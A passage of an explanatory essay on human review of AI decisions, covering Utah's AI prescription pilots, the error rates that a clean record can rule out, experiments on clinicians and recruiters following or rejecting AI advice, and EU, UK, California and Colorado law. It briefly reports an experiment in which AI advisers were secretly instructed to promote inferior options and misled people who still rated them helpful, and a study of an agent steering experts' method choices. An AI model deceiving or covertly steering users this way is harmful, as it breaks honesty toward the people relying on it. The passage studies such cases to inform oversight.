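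Responsibility for errors is less clear than for the eye-screening device. Utah agreed not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal they left to the AI. Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. In May, the office proposed removing the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals. But in August, Jaiswal and colleagues still described terms that capped damages and required private arbitration. The company carries malpractice insurance, and the state's agreement preserves patients' legal remedies, but the terms could make those remedies harder to use.

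### New prescriptions for acne

In October 2026 Utah began a pilot with Nolla Health, whose AI writes first prescriptions for acne. This takes more judgement than a renewal, since no doctor has already chosen the treatment, but the software can choose only from a short list of products applied to the skin. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of supervision. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

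Nolla's contract is firmer on liability than Doctronic's. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) prohibits user terms that limit the company's liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. Stevens (2026) reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that the state has also brought in outside evaluators for its new health pilots. The state should then rely less on companies' own doctors to judge their products.

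### What a clean record can prove

Suppose physicians find no errors in Nolla's first 100 prescriptions. The true error rate could still be well above zero. If it is *q*, the probability of seeing no errors in *n* independent cases is

(1 − *q*)ⁿ.

A system with a true error rate of 3% would get through 100 cases without an error about 5% of the time. Statisticians conventionally use 5% as the cutoff, so 100 cases without an error rule out error rates above about 3%, with 95% confidence. For *n* cases without an error, the upper limit is roughly 3/*n*. The same rule gave the number of audits a bank would need to check cases in which its officers and software agreed.

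| Cases with no errors | Highest error rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla, approval in advance) | 3.0% |
| 250 (Doctronic, approval in advance, one drug class) | 1.2% |
| 500 (Nolla, approval in advance and later review) | 0.6% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

If Nolla then treated 20,000 patients, an error rate of 0.6% would affect 120 of them. One error among the first 100 would raise the highest plausible error rate to about 4.7%, so the state should decide in advance how many errors it will accept.

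The calculation assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they notice only 60%, the true error rate could still be about 1% even after 500 patients with no recorded errors. It also assumes that later patients resemble the first ones and that the software stays the same. If a company updates its model after the 500th patient, the record doesn't cover the new version.

Checking a weekly sample is more likely to reveal common errors than rare ones. Suppose a physician checks 20 prescriptions a week. If the error rate rises to 2%, each week's sample has about a one in three chance of including an error, so the physician would typically need about three weeks to see one. If one prescription in 1,000 contains a dangerous error, the physician has about a 35% chance of checking for a year without finding any.

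### Rare harms and repeated errors

Doctronic would need about 30,000 cases without serious harm to rule out a serious harm rate above 1 in 10,000. Collecting them would take nearly ten years at the rate of requests between January and September. Comparing doctors' decisions with the AI's would also not reveal a harm that neither foresaw, such as a stroke months after a renewal. The state would have to link renewals to later hospital records to find such harms.

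Human doctors don't have to treat 30,000 patients without a serious error before working alone. They qualify through years of training and examinations, and each doctor's mistakes affect a limited number of people. A software fault can affect far more patients before anyone notices it. If a faulty update caused errors in 5% of 10,000 weekly prescription renewals, it would affect 500 patients in the first week, while a doctor with the same error rate who handled 200 renewals a week would affect ten. A cap on the number of cases the system decides, raised as evidence accumulates, would limit the damage from a fault that early testing missed.

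Software can also repeat its error when a person seeks a second opinion from someone who uses the same system. Suppose three clinics each wrongly refuse 10% of eligible patients. If their errors are unrelated, all three will wrongly refuse only one eligible patient in 1,000. If they use the same software with the same data, that could rise to as many as 100 in 1,000. In a 2021 model of hiring, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that when several firms adopt the same algorithm, their decisions can become worse overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than any firm's own judgement.

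The same uniformity makes errors easier to correct. Once engineers find a fault, they can fix it for every future patient, whereas retraining hundreds of doctors is slow and uncertain. But people have to find the fault first, so when many organisations share a system, those affected by its decisions need to be able to appeal to someone who does not rely on it.

### The claim to a human decision

Some critics would object even to a system that met all these conditions, because they think people are owed a human decision on some matters, however accurate the alternative is. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argued in 2019 that in a democracy, those who judge others should be liable to be judged in turn. A human judge who sends someone to prison could one day stand trial under the same law, but software never could.

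In 2020, Aziz Huq rejected a general right to a human decision. Human decision-makers can be biased, and they cannot always explain their own reasons. Huq instead proposed a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. That right seems more useful to a patient with diabetes, because whether a photograph shows retinal damage is a question of fact, and the patient gains little from having a human answer it less accurately.

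The objection is stronger when a decision requires someone to choose between values or to consider a plea for an exception. Ruth Adeyemi, the caterer with three months of missing income, wanted the bank to understand why the gap should not count against her. More accurate software might have approved her loan without considering her explanation, and she probably would not have complained. But if the software had refused her, she would have had reason to want a person who could hear her explanation and change the result.

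The right to appeal meets part of the claim to a human decision, and so does the chance to choose a human in advance. Doctronic's patients can request a doctor at any stage, which respects the wishes of anyone who can wait for one. A ban on automated prescription renewals would protect the right to a human decision, but a patient with no regular doctor may have no way to use that right. The case for a human is stronger when an institution imposes the decision, as with a prison sentence or the removal of a benefit, because the person cannot opt out and the institution can choose to pay for a human to decide.

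## Do people correct a system's errors when they review its output?

Human sign-off protects people only if reviewers catch a good share of a system's mistakes and leave most of its right answers alone. Building human authority into the software depends on the same ability, because a locked first answer or a second officer is worthwhile only if it improves decisions. If reviewers usually make decisions worse, the case for letting a reliable system decide is much stronger. Researchers have run well over a hundred experiments on people working with AI, and the results depend heavily on who the reviewers are and what they are reviewing.

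### Joint accuracy

*Joint accuracy* is the accuracy of the final decisions when a person reviews the system's output. For a yes-or-no decision, it depends on the system's accuracy *a*, the share *w* of right outputs that the reviewer overturns, and the share *r* of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects:

*joint accuracy = a(1 − w) + (1 − a)r*.

This is the earlier formula for errors under sign-off, rearranged and with *r* in place of *c*. Researchers call accepting wrong outputs *over-reliance*, which lowers *r*, and rejecting right ones *under-reliance*, which raises *w*.

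Suppose a system is right in 90% of cases, and a reviewer overturns 10% of its right outputs and corrects 40% of its wrong ones. In 1,000 cases, the reviewer fixes 40 of the system's 100 errors and adds 90 new ones, so accuracy falls from 90% to 85%. To break even without overturning fewer right outputs, the reviewer would have to correct 90% of the errors.

Review raises accuracy only if

*r / w > a / (1 − a)*.

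The more accurate a system is, the better a reviewer must be at telling its wrong outputs from its right ones to improve the results. If the system is right 60% of the time, the reviewer must be more than 1.5 times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a right one. At 90% accuracy the ratio must exceed 9, and at 99% it must exceed 99. The reviewer in the example has a ratio of 4, and so would improve the results of any system with an accuracy below 80% and worsen the results of any system above that.

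The accuracy of people reviewing a system's output should be compared with the accuracy of people working without it, as well as with the system's own. If the system is poor, reviewers can be more accurate than the system but less accurate than they would be without it, and a hospital in that position should switch the software off.

The formula also counts every error equally. If the 40 errors the reviewer fixed were missed tumours and the 90 new ones were unnecessary scans, a hospital might accept the lower accuracy. When errors differ that much in harm, an organisation should calculate *r* and *w* separately for each kind.

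### Physicians with a failing AI

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether doctors and medical students would notice when a medical AI that had worked well began to fail (*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*). The 48 German-speaking participants included 18 final-year medical students, 19 doctors in their first years of practice and 11 experienced doctors. Each listened to 40 recorded heart sounds, looked at two visual displays of each sound, and classified it as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI.

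The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests. Its actual accuracy was about 90% on the first ten recordings, 60% on the next ten, 50% on the ten after that and 0% on the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with the display of a different recording, as an extra sign that something had gone wrong. Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The rest classified the recording first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own.

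Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Afterwards, only six participants (12.5%) reported that the AI had become less reliable. That share rose to 37.5% when participants were asked directly about changes in the system.

In the first block, the AI scored 90% and the participants scored 81%. To score that low, they must have rejected between 10% and 21% of the AI's correct answers, depending on how many of its errors they corrected. In the last block, every AI answer was wrong, so accuracy there equals *r*, the share of errors corrected. The participants corrected 58%, and tossing a coin would have corrected half.

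Answering before seeing the AI's answer did not help participants. In the last block, those who answered first scored 52%, against 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The first group's initial answers had not become significantly less accurate over the four blocks, so some of them must have classified a recording correctly and then switched to a wrong answer. Their confidence in their initial answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI, which suggests that when people disagreed with a supposedly 96% accurate system, they doubted themselves first.

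With 24 people in each group and ten recordings in the block, the gap between 52% and 65% has a margin of error of about 14 points. The experiment is weak evidence that judging first does harm, and better evidence that it doesn't reliably solve the problem. Schlicker and colleagues found that experience made no difference, but with 11 experienced doctors they could have detected only a large effect. The participants had no patient to examine and no other clinical information. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness may have played a part, and the last block combined the AI's errors with mismatched displays, so their effects can't be separated. Few real systems go from 90% accuracy to zero within 40 cases. A slower decline would probably be even harder for one doctor to notice, although a hospital that tracked results across all its doctors might see it.

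### Accepting wrong advice

Even before today's language models, research found that doctors follow wrong advice. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly and the least experienced rated 80% correctly. Experience helped when the suggestion was wrong, but accuracy still fell to 46% for the very experienced and 20% for the least experienced.

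In a larger experiment published the same year, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to identify the causes of breathing failure in written cases with chest X-rays. The clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. Predictions from a sound model raised their accuracy by about 3 percentage points, and predictions from a deliberately biased one lowered it by about 11. The researchers also showed some clinicians which parts of the image the model had used. This should have exposed the biased model, but it made no significant difference.

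Training in AI does not solve the problem either. In 2025 Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each physician worked on six written cases with advice from a language model. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three of the cases. These physicians scored about 73%, compared with 85% for those who received sound advice. Because both groups had advice, the trial does not show how the physicians would have done without it. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that most of the evidence of harm from reliance on AI comes from single or limited studies, which do not establish how large or lasting the harm is.

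People can also follow bad advice on decisions about their own lives. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people rated four options, consulted an AI and rated the options again. The decisions were everyday ones, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to respond to a fight with a friend. Some of the AI advisers had a hidden instruction to promote an inferior option. They raised the share of people who preferred that option by up to 38 percentage points for financial decisions and 20 for emotional ones, and more than three quarters of the people they misled called them helpful. A deceptive adviser is an extreme case, but the result shows that satisfaction surveys are a poor way for an employer or a hospital to find out whether a system gives good advice.

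### Bias that no single case reveals

A reviewer can catch an error only if the case contains some sign of it. A biased recommendation may contain none, because it can look reasonable by itself. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), a University of Washington study, examined this problem with 528 people in the United States who chose candidates for 16 occupations.

In each round, a participant had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and pick three people to interview. Four candidates were about equally qualified. Two were White men, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men. The researchers signalled this through names and memberships. The fifth candidate had experience in a different occupation. Each participant completed one round without AI and three with simulated AI recommendations, which were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased.

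For high-status jobs, participants without AI picked more White than non-White candidates 49% of the time. That rose to 90% when the AI recommended only White candidates, and fell to 9% when it recommended only non-White candidates. A moderately biased AI, which imitated the preferences that the researchers had measured in real language models, favoured White candidates for high-status jobs about 74% of the time. Participants using it did so 75% of the time, so their review removed essentially none of the bias. Participants departed from the AI somewhat more often, about 15% of the time, when it made severely biased recommendations for low-status jobs.

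Participants who rated the recommendations as poor or unimportant were still influenced by them in some conditions. One possible remedy is an implicit association test, which uses reaction times to measure how strongly people associate race with status. Participants who took the test before choosing picked candidates who did not fit the stereotype up to 13 points more often than other participants, but no single comparison between the groups was statistically significant.

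The experiment measures the recommendations' influence more directly than participants' carelessness. The four main candidates were equally qualified, so no choice among them was wrong, and a participant who used the recommendation to break a tie was behaving sensibly. Reading each file carefully would not reveal the discrimination, because it appears only across many jobs. An employer who compared selection rates by race would find it easily.

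Wilson and colleagues drew their participants from an online panel rather than from professional recruiters, and excluded the 15% of rounds in which participants picked the unqualified candidate. Because the qualified candidates had equal résumés, the recommendation was one of the few things that distinguished them, so the effect would probably be smaller in a more varied pool. In an article for Brookings, a US research institute, the researchers argue that requiring a human in the loop is not enough to deal with this kind of influence. That conclusion seems sound for rules that require only a reviewer.

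### Choices without a right answer

Much professional work consists of choices that competent people would make differently. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, published by Anthropic in October 2026, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin report an experiment on such choices. They asked 50 specialists in causal analysis, the statistics of what causes what, to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The specialists then had to recommend either expanding the programme or ending it.

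In the study described in *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026), specialists working with an AI agent faced four choices of method, each with two defensible options, such as measuring farms by crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent. Without the specialists' knowledge, the researchers tossed a coin for each choice to decide which option the agent would favour, then told the agent to make the best honest case for it.

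Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Because a coin toss decided which option the agent favoured, someone who ignored it would still have matched it half the time. A better measure of its influence is that an option was 72 percentage points more likely to be chosen when the agent favoured it. The agent's preference between expanding and ending the programme made a difference of only 17 points to the final recommendation, which was not statistically significant. But the four coin tosses about method were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common one. The agent seems to have influenced the conclusion mainly by influencing the steps that led to it.

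More than half of the specialists considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. An investigator who read such explanations in a bank's files would conclude that the officer had reasoned independently. The written reasons that several designs for human authority require therefore cannot prove that the person who wrote them made the judgement.

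The experiment cannot show that anyone made a mistake, because both options were always defensible. The choices did not affect a real cooperative, so a specialist might also have seen little reason to argue with a reasonable suggestion. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the study, the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. The late registration cannot account for an effect as large as 72 points, but it matters more for the smaller results.

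### Rejecting right advice

Reviewers also reject advice they should have taken. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (Playford, Brescacin and colleagues, 2026), five American cardiologists read 200 heart ultrasound scans with and without an AI's assessment. Half of the scans came from patients with severe aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart, which can be fatal without treatment. The AI flagged all 100 of those scans.

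The cardiologists recognised 79.4% of the severe cases unaided and 83.8% with the AI's correct prompts, a difference that could be due to chance. In 500 readings of severe cases, that is about 103 misses without the AI and 81 with it. Most misses involved a form of the disease in which the pressure difference across the valve is lower than doctors expect. The cardiologists recognised 66% of these cases alone and 72% with the AI. The AI affected their speed more than their conclusions, cutting reading time by a quarter, from 6.0 minutes to 4.5.

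The cardiologists had some reason for caution, because the AI also flagged 18 of the 50 scans that showed moderate disease. A cardiologist who accepted every flag would have called some of those patients severe. The AI's perfect record on severe cases may partly reflect the trial's design, because the software automatically applies a valve-area limit that the researchers also used to define the harder form of the disease. All five cardiologists worked at one hospital, and the AI's maker sponsored the trial. Two of the five did improve significantly. Playford and colleagues suggest that long-standing habits explain why the most experienced cardiologists resisted the AI, but a sample of five is too small to establish that.

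In 2024 Ethan Goh and colleagues found a similar pattern with a language model. They gave 50 physicians written cases to diagnose and let half of them use OpenAI's GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, later said that many physicians had used the model like a search engine and kept to their own diagnosis when it disagreed. When the researchers tested the model alone, they gave it the whole case in a carefully written prompt, so some of the gap reflects how the physicians used the model as well as their rejection of its answers.

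### The wider record

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled the results of 106 experiments in a 2024 meta-analysis. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combination usually did better than people alone, but on average it did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by a small margin of 0.23 standard deviations. The losses came from tasks in which people made decisions, while there were signs of a gain in tasks in which they created something, such as text.

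The average combines losses and gains. When the AI was better than people, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the AI alone. When people were better, adding the AI raised performance by 0.46 standard deviations compared with the people alone. The experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023, so few involved modern language models. Models have improved greatly since then, and more tasks now fall into the first group, where adding a person lowered performance.

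Later trials with language models have been more encouraging than the one from 2024. Goh and colleagues reported in 2025 that physicians who used GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher on decisions about managing a patient's care than physicians with conventional sources, and about the same as GPT-4 alone. In a 2025 trial by Everett and colleagues, 70 clinicians used an assistant that compared its diagnosis with theirs and commented on the differences. They scored 82% to 85%, against 75% with conventional sources and 90% for the AI alone. Showing clinicians the disagreements seems to have helped them accept more of the good advice.

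Sometimes people improve on a strong model. In *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists read scan reports and sorted deposits in patients' neck arteries into six classes. The two senior radiologists classified 77.0% of the arteries correctly on their own and 92.3% with DeepSeek-R1, a language model. The two junior radiologists' accuracy rose from 61.8% to 87.8%.

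The model alone assessed 87.4% of the arteries correctly in the full group of patients. If it did equally well on the sample that the radiologists read, the senior pair must have corrected at least 38% of its errors. The junior pair's accuracy was almost exactly the same as the model's, as it would have been if they had copied its answers. The pattern was the same with a smaller model, which scored 81.5% alone. With its help, the senior pair reached 87.5% and the junior pair 83.1%.

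The radiologists always worked unaided first, so practice may account for some of the gain. The answers counted as correct were also experts' conclusions from the same written reports, which may differ from what was in the arteries. Still, the senior pair's results show that review can improve on a good system's accuracy.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing written cases (Goh and colleagues, 2024) | 74% | 92% | 76% |
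| Recognising severe aortic stenosis (Playford and colleagues) | 79% | 100% | 84% |
| Diagnosing with an assistant that discusses disagreements (Everett and colleagues, 2025) | 75% | 90% | 82–85% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews (an experiment in the meta-analysis) | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying artery deposits, junior radiologists (Wang and colleagues) | 62% | 87% | 88% |
| Classifying artery deposits, senior radiologists (Wang and colleagues) | 77% | 87% | 92% |
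| Identifying birds (an experiment in the meta-analysis) | 81% | 73% | 90% |

### When judging first helps

Judging first failed in the heart-sound experiment, which conflicts with an influential earlier result. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos asked 199 people to change one ingredient in a meal so that it had fewer carbohydrates but a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested a change and was right 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion with an explanation straight away. Others had to either make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion or click to ask for it. Together, these three designs reduced over-reliance on the AI. People liked the most effective designs least, and people who enjoy hard thinking benefited most. Because the main comparison grouped the three designs, the reduction cannot be attributed to judging first alone.

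The veterinary radiologists described earlier also agreed less with the AI when they had to answer first, whether it was right or wrong, so judging first raised both *r* and *w*. A design that makes people more independent in this way helps when the system is weak but lowers joint accuracy when it is strong. Suppose judging first raises *r* from 0.40 to 0.55 and *w* from 0.05 to 0.10. Joint accuracy then rises from 73% to 76% with a system that is 60% accurate, but falls from 89.5% to 86.5% with one that is 90% accurate.

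The heart-sound experiment does not fit even that account, since the people who judged first corrected fewer errors from an AI that was always wrong. One possible reason is that they were allowed to revise, and a first answer does not protect people who abandon it as soon as the system disagrees. Other experiments also suggest that judging first may not protect people. In the Anthropic study, specialists who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when an agent favoured the opposite option. In the fitness-tracker experiment, deceptive advisers misled people who had already rated the options. Everett and colleagues found no significant difference between clinicians who gave their diagnosis before seeing the AI's and those who gave it afterwards.

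On present evidence, a bank or hospital should not expect accuracy to rise just because reviewers judge a case before seeing the system's output. But if reviewers record their first answers, the organisation can see when the system changed someone's mind, and can work out *r* and *w* once it knows the right answers. Schlicker and colleagues add that regular independent judgements may help doctors keep their diagnostic skills.

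### What separates success from failure

The strongest predictor in the meta-analysis was whether people were better at the task than the AI. People who were better than the AI at identifying birds seem to have known when to trust it and when to trust themselves. But people who did little better than chance at spotting fake hotel reviews had no good basis for overruling a system that was right 73% of the time. This supports Bainbridge's objection to asking people to monitor a system that outperforms them.

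A weaker reviewer can still help by knowing something the system does not. In 2023 Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues varied what professional radiologists could see when they read chest X-rays. Seeing the patient's history improved their assessments, but seeing an AI's predictions did not consistently improve them, because the radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own reading and treated the two as independent even though both came from the same image. The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists could overcome these mistakes, a hospital should usually give each case to either a radiologist or the AI, rather than to a radiologist assisted by AI. That supports deferral over sign-off, at least for reading images.

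It also matters whether a person can check the output with reasonable effort. In the artery experiment, the prompt had the model identify types of tissue from the report's descriptions and then apply published rules, so a radiologist could compare each step with the text. The heart-sound AI gave only "normal" or "abnormal", so a doctor could do little to check it except listen again. Sánchez finds that AI has improved doctors' performance in narrow detection tasks, such as finding growths during a colonoscopy, where the software marks a spot for the doctor to look at. The one trial of open-ended diagnosis in that review, which tested GPT-4, found no improvement.

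Expertise helps people reject a system's wrong outputs, but it may also lead them to reject correct ones. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes 20 professionals who thought aloud while using an AI agent on a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. People who delegated more to the agent completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's work, and they finished less of the test. An employer who measured only how much people completed would therefore have favored those who checked least. The cardiologists were also experts, and they still dismissed correct prompts.

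Reviewers can correct an error only if it is visible in the case they are reviewing. A wrong diagnosis may contradict a scan, and a misread income may contradict a bank statement. But a preference for White applicants is not visible in any single application, so someone who reviews applications one at a time cannot be responsible for finding it.

### What laboratory tasks cannot show

Researchers need errors to study, so they include far more of them than a working system would produce. The AI was wrong about half the heart sounds and 30% of the later mammograms. If a system errs in 2% of cases, a reviewer sees 49 correct outputs for every error and may get used to agreeing. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people who searched images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Reviewers at work may therefore catch a smaller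 share of errors than reviewers in experiments.

Working professionals also have advantages over participants in experiments. A doctor can examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague, and a loan officer can phone the applicant. Most experiments remove these options so that everyone judges the same evidence, but this also removes the information that makes a human reviewer most useful. Participants also know that no patient will suffer and no applicant will lose a job if they get a case wrong. Being accountable for real decisions might make them more careful or more inclined to agree with the system.

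An experiment that lasts an hour cannot show how reliance on a system changes over months. People may learn where the system tends to fail and correct it more accurately, if they find out how their cases turned out. They may also stop checking its output. Trials in working clinics and records of loan officers' overrides capture some of these effects, but researchers seldom know the right answer for every case.

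An organisation can measure its own *r* with planted errors, but natural errors take longer to collect, especially when the system rarely makes them. If a system errs in 2% of cases, finding 50 errors takes about 2,500 reviewed cases in which someone has independently established the correct answer. A clinic that saw ten such cases a day would need about 250 working days, and its supplier might well replace the model before then.

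## When the law treats a recommendation as a decision

The main laws on automated decisions in Europe, the United Kingdom, California and Colorado apply tests such as whether a person took part in the decision, what that person read and whether they had the power to reject the recommendation. These are easier to check than how often reviewers catch errors planted in their files, which the laws do not require an organisation to measure. The answers determine whether a company that uses a score has to tell the people it affects, let them object, or stop using the score in that way.

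### Europe's ban and the SCHUFA judgment

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU's Court of Justice reads this as a ban with three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must still let the person ask for human intervention, state their view and contest the result.

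European regulators said in 2018 guidelines that a company cannot escape the ban on "solely" automated decisions just by having someone sign them. They count a person's involvement only if that person has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. A doctor who signs a batch of denials without opening the files would not meet that standard.

The guidelines left a gap where one company calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, estimates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the estimates to lenders. After a lender refused a loan to an applicant identified as OQ, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and an outline of its method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.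 On that view, OQ could not get an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA did not have to give one and the lender did not know how the score worked.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice rejected SCHUFA's argument (case C-634/21). It ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal.

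Under the judgment, whether a score counts as a decision depends on how the customer uses it. Suppose two banks buy the same score. One refuses nearly everyone who scores below 40, while the other has officers read each file and lends to a third of those people. The score is probably a decision about the first bank's applicants and probably not about the second's, but the supplier may not know how either bank uses it. The Court did not say how heavily a customer must rely on a score for it to count as a decision. A supplier that wants to stay outside Article 22 therefore has a reason to find out how its customers treat low scores, and perhaps to restrict that use by contract.

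### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates an AI system whether the system or a person makes the individual decision. Its list of high-risk uses includes filtering job applications, evaluating candidates and assessing creditworthiness. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence the outcome of decisions. The exemption can apply to software that performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, checks whether decisions depart from earlier patterns, or prepares material for an assessment. A program that translates CVs or sorts them by vacancy might qualify.

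However, the exemption never covers profiling, the automated evaluation of personal characteristics such as someone's performance at work or financial situation. A score that predicts how well an applicant will do the job is profiling, so its supplier cannot avoid the high-risk rules by arguing that recruiters read every application carefully.

Article 14 requires the supplier to design a high-risk system so that the people who oversee it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. A supplier might try to meet that requirement with an on-screen warning, which may do little. In the experiment with 457 hospital clinicians, showing them what a biased model's output was based on did not protect them from its mistakes.

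Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a person to make each decision, so a system that makes decisions itself can comply if people can monitor it and step in. Article 26 requires employers and banks to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It does not mention time separately, although a reviewer with a minute per file can make little use of these.

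The EU has postponed the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, it moved the start from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. So the more a decision relies on a score, the harder it should be to show that the human involvement was meaningful.

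The UK now generally allows solely automated decisions if the organisation provides the safeguards in Article 22C, whereas the EU bans them unless an exception applies. The organisation must tell people about the decision, let them comment on and contest it, and give them access to a human who can intervene. Article 22B keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin.

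The law does not define "meaningful", but Article 22D lets ministers specify by regulation what counts. For now, the best guide is the ICO's view that the red rejections in its red, amber and green case study were solely automated. On that view, some decisions are solely automated and others are not, even when the same manager handled them on the same afternoon. This is awkward for an employer that wants one answer for its whole hiring process, but it reflects what happened to each applicant.

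### California's three conditions

California's privacy regulator has written rules on automated decisions that companies must follow from 1 January 2027. They apply only where technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that this means using an output to make a significant decision without human involvement. For a person's involvement to count, that person must:

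- know how to interpret and use the output;
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information;
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

According to the National Law Review, the definition can include basic rule-based software such as credit scoring, and even a spreadsheet, if it takes the place of human judgement. A company therefore could not escape the definition by arguing, as Cigna has about PxDx, that its tool is too simple to be AI.

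If the rules apply, the company must give notice before using the technology, explain on request how the technology reached an output, and offer either a way to opt out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. The last duty has exceptions, including one for a tool that an employer uses solely to assess whether applicants can do the job, provided that the tool works and does not unlawfully discriminate. Many small companies fall outside the rules, which cover only businesses that have annual revenue above about $28 million, handle the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or make more than half their revenue from selling or sharing personal data.

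A company that meets the three conditions is exempt from all of these duties. That is a broad exemption for having a reviewer who, experiments suggest, may change little. In the University of Washington study, people read the résumés and could choose anyone they liked, but still reproduced a moderately biased AI's preferences almost exactly. An employer whose recruiters behaved this way could plausibly meet all three conditions. Discrimination law would still protect its applicants, but these rules would not entitle them to learn that software had scored them, so they would have little reason to suspect it.

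### Colorado's test of influence

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered systems that made a consequential decision or were a "substantial factor" in making one, but it never took effect. Its replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), sets a lower threshold, covering systems that "materially influence" such a decision. The system's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. The law may still apply when a person has full authority over the final decision. Unlike California, Colorado makes no exception for small companies, and its law covers nonprofits.

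The act exempts tools that people use solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for human review. This favours designs that show evidence without a recommendation. However, the exemption does not cover a summary that contains a score, a prediction or any "other inference" that materially influences the outcome. The attorney general's draft rules of August 2026 defined "other inference" as any opinion, characterisation or non-objective conclusion. Under that definition, the law does not cover a summary that records "no income from March to May", but it may cover one that describes the applicant's income as "unstable", because that is a judgement.

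The word "route" could cause trouble because it covers both sending a form to the right department, which is clerical work, and sending some applications to a queue that nobody reads, which decides their outcome. The act separately excludes administrative routing only where it does not materially influence access to a job, a loan or another covered service, and that test seems the better guide to what legislators meant.

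In Colorado, when a covered system contributes to a refusal, the company must explain the decision and the system's role within 30 days. The person refused can correct inaccurate data and ask for a human review, which the company must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must consider the primary evidence, have the authority to override the decision and not default to the system's output. Colorado therefore treats human review mainly as a remedy after a refusal, while in California it is a reason not to apply the rules at all.

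Under the August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, the reviewer should, where feasible, be neither the person who made the original decision nor that person's subordinate. Managers may not steer the reviewer, and AI may not assist with the review. The company would have to record what evidence the reviewer had, when the review took place and why the reviewer confirmed or changed the result.

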